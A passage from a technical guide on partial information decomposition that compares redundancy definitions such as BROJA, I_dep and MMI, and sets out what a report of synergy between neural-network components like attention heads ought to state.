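Ω = (n − 2) H(X1,...,Xn) + Σ [ H(Xi) − H(all variables except Xi) ].

O-information (Ω) is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. With three variables, it equals C. It treats every variable alike, so three identical heads have an O-information of +1 bit for each bit they share, even if an unrelated output is included as a fourth variable. O-information therefore describes dependence within a group of components, and that dependence may have nothing to do with the task. Like C, it can also be zero because redundancy in one part of the system cancels synergy in another.

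*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoids some of this cancellation by assigning three numbers to each input feature of a model. The first is the feature's mutual information with the target. The second is its feature-wise synergy, the largest extra information it provides in combination with any group of other features, beyond what it provides alone. The third is its feature-wise redundancy, which is how much this extra information falls when the group includes all the other features.

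In their example, the target is the XOR of two features, and a third feature duplicates the first. Comparing the first feature with all the others merged gives it a score of zero, because the duplicate already supplies what it would add. The method gives the first feature 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy, which shows that it is useful in combination with the second feature but can be replaced by the duplicate.

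This redundancy arises because the features duplicate the ability to complete the XOR. It is not a PID atom shared by single sources, because the first feature has no information about the target by itself, so every non-negative definition gives it zero redundancy with any other source. Feature-wise synergy is closer to PID because it is a lower bound on the synergy between the feature and the chosen group.

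Westphal and colleagues avoid searching every group by assuming that features never combine synergistically to reproduce another feature. The XOR copy violates this assumption, since any two of its sources determine the third. Such combinations may or may not be rare in neural networks, so a researcher would need to test the assumption before applying the method to neurons.

### Choosing a definition by the question

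These checks may leave a range too wide to be useful. The synergy share of pair A, for instance, could be 25% or 63%. A researcher who needs one number has to decide what "shared" should mean. Liardi and colleagues suggest starting from the application and the kind of data. Their considerations narrow the choice among the main definitions as follows:

| Question | Definitions that remain if the answer is yes |
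|---|---|
| Should two independent sources share nothing about a target that is just the pair of them? | BROJA, I_dep, I_ccs |
| Must every atom be non-negative? | I_min, MMI; also BROJA and I_dep for two sources |
| Must redundancy about parts of the target add up to redundancy about the whole? | I_pm, I_sx |
| Are the data continuous? | MMI, I_dep, I_ccs and an approximation of BROJA for Gaussian data; I_sx more generally |

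The answer to the first question is usually yes when the sources are the present states of two components and the target is their joint next state. This is a reason to avoid MMI in this kind of analysis, where it is most popular.

Atoms must be non-negative if they represent amounts of information that someone could transmit or use, but they can be negative if information means a change in what one should believe about a particular outcome. Liardi and colleagues also describe two pictures of the sources. In one, the sources jointly construct the target, as attention heads do when they add their outputs to a shared signal. In the other, the sources are partial observations of something that already exists, as when neurons respond to an image. These pictures lead to different expectations, so a definition may seem wrong in one and reasonable in the other.

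A composite target is a problem only if the researcher wants to analyse it in stages. Otherwise, they can apply BROJA or I_dep to the joint target in a single step.

For noisy data, Liardi and colleagues recommend a continuous definition, one whose atoms change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. I_ccs is not continuous. For systems studied at several scales, they recommend an additive definition, under which the redundancy of two independent subsystems is the sum of their separate redundancies. BROJA is the only additive definition in the table.

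Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two heads combine information about their joint next state, and wants the answer as a percentage. The definition should assign no shared information to independent heads and give non-negative atoms, which leaves BROJA and I_dep. BROJA suits the question of whether one head could replace the other as a predictor. I_dep is better if the result should depend on how the heads actually relate to each other. If the researcher wants the 16 atoms of ΦID, Mediano and colleagues provide a version based on I_ccs, but it allows negative atoms.

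The researcher should choose which definitions to use before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to prefer the one that supports the hypothesis. A second definition is most informative if it differs from the first on the point in dispute, as BROJA differs from MMI on unrelated components.

### What to report

Riedl and Rosas propose synergy as evidence of emergence but leave the redundancy function open, so a claim of this kind is incomplete until the researcher names one. For two sources, Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting C and the width of the admissible range. They also recommend testing whether the system differs from the highest-entropy model with the same pairwise marginals, and matching the wording to the evidence:

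| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The components have net synergy | A negative C |
| They have a certain amount or percentage of synergy | A named definition, together with the admissible range |
| Pairwise relations cannot account for all the synergy | A significant difference from the pairwise model |
| The components act jointly on the target | An experiment, or assumptions about causes and about what counts as an interaction |

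A Gaussian analysis can't support the third claim, because a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its pairwise correlations. This applies to both attention-head studies that used ΦID, regardless of how they defined redundancy.

A report of synergy between components of a network should therefore state:

- what the sources and the target are, the time between them, and which number represents each component, such as the length of its output vector;
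- the individual and joint mutual informations in bits, with the sample size, the estimation method and any binning;
- the co-information and the admissible range, or r̄ and v̄ for a large group;
- the definition, its version and the software, with the reason why it suits the question;
- whether any ranking is in bits or percentages, and whether it holds across the admissible range;
- for a ranking used to choose which components to remove, the results of simpler rankings, such as those missing from the synergistic-core study.

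Under the Gaussian assumption above, each head in pair A provides 0.30 bit about the target and the two together provide 0.80 bit. The net synergy is therefore 0.20 bit, and every non-negative definition gives a synergy between 0.20 and 0.50 bit. I_dep gives 0.29 bit, while BROJA and MMI both give 0.50 bit. Pair A's rank relative to pair B depends on which of these definitions one uses.
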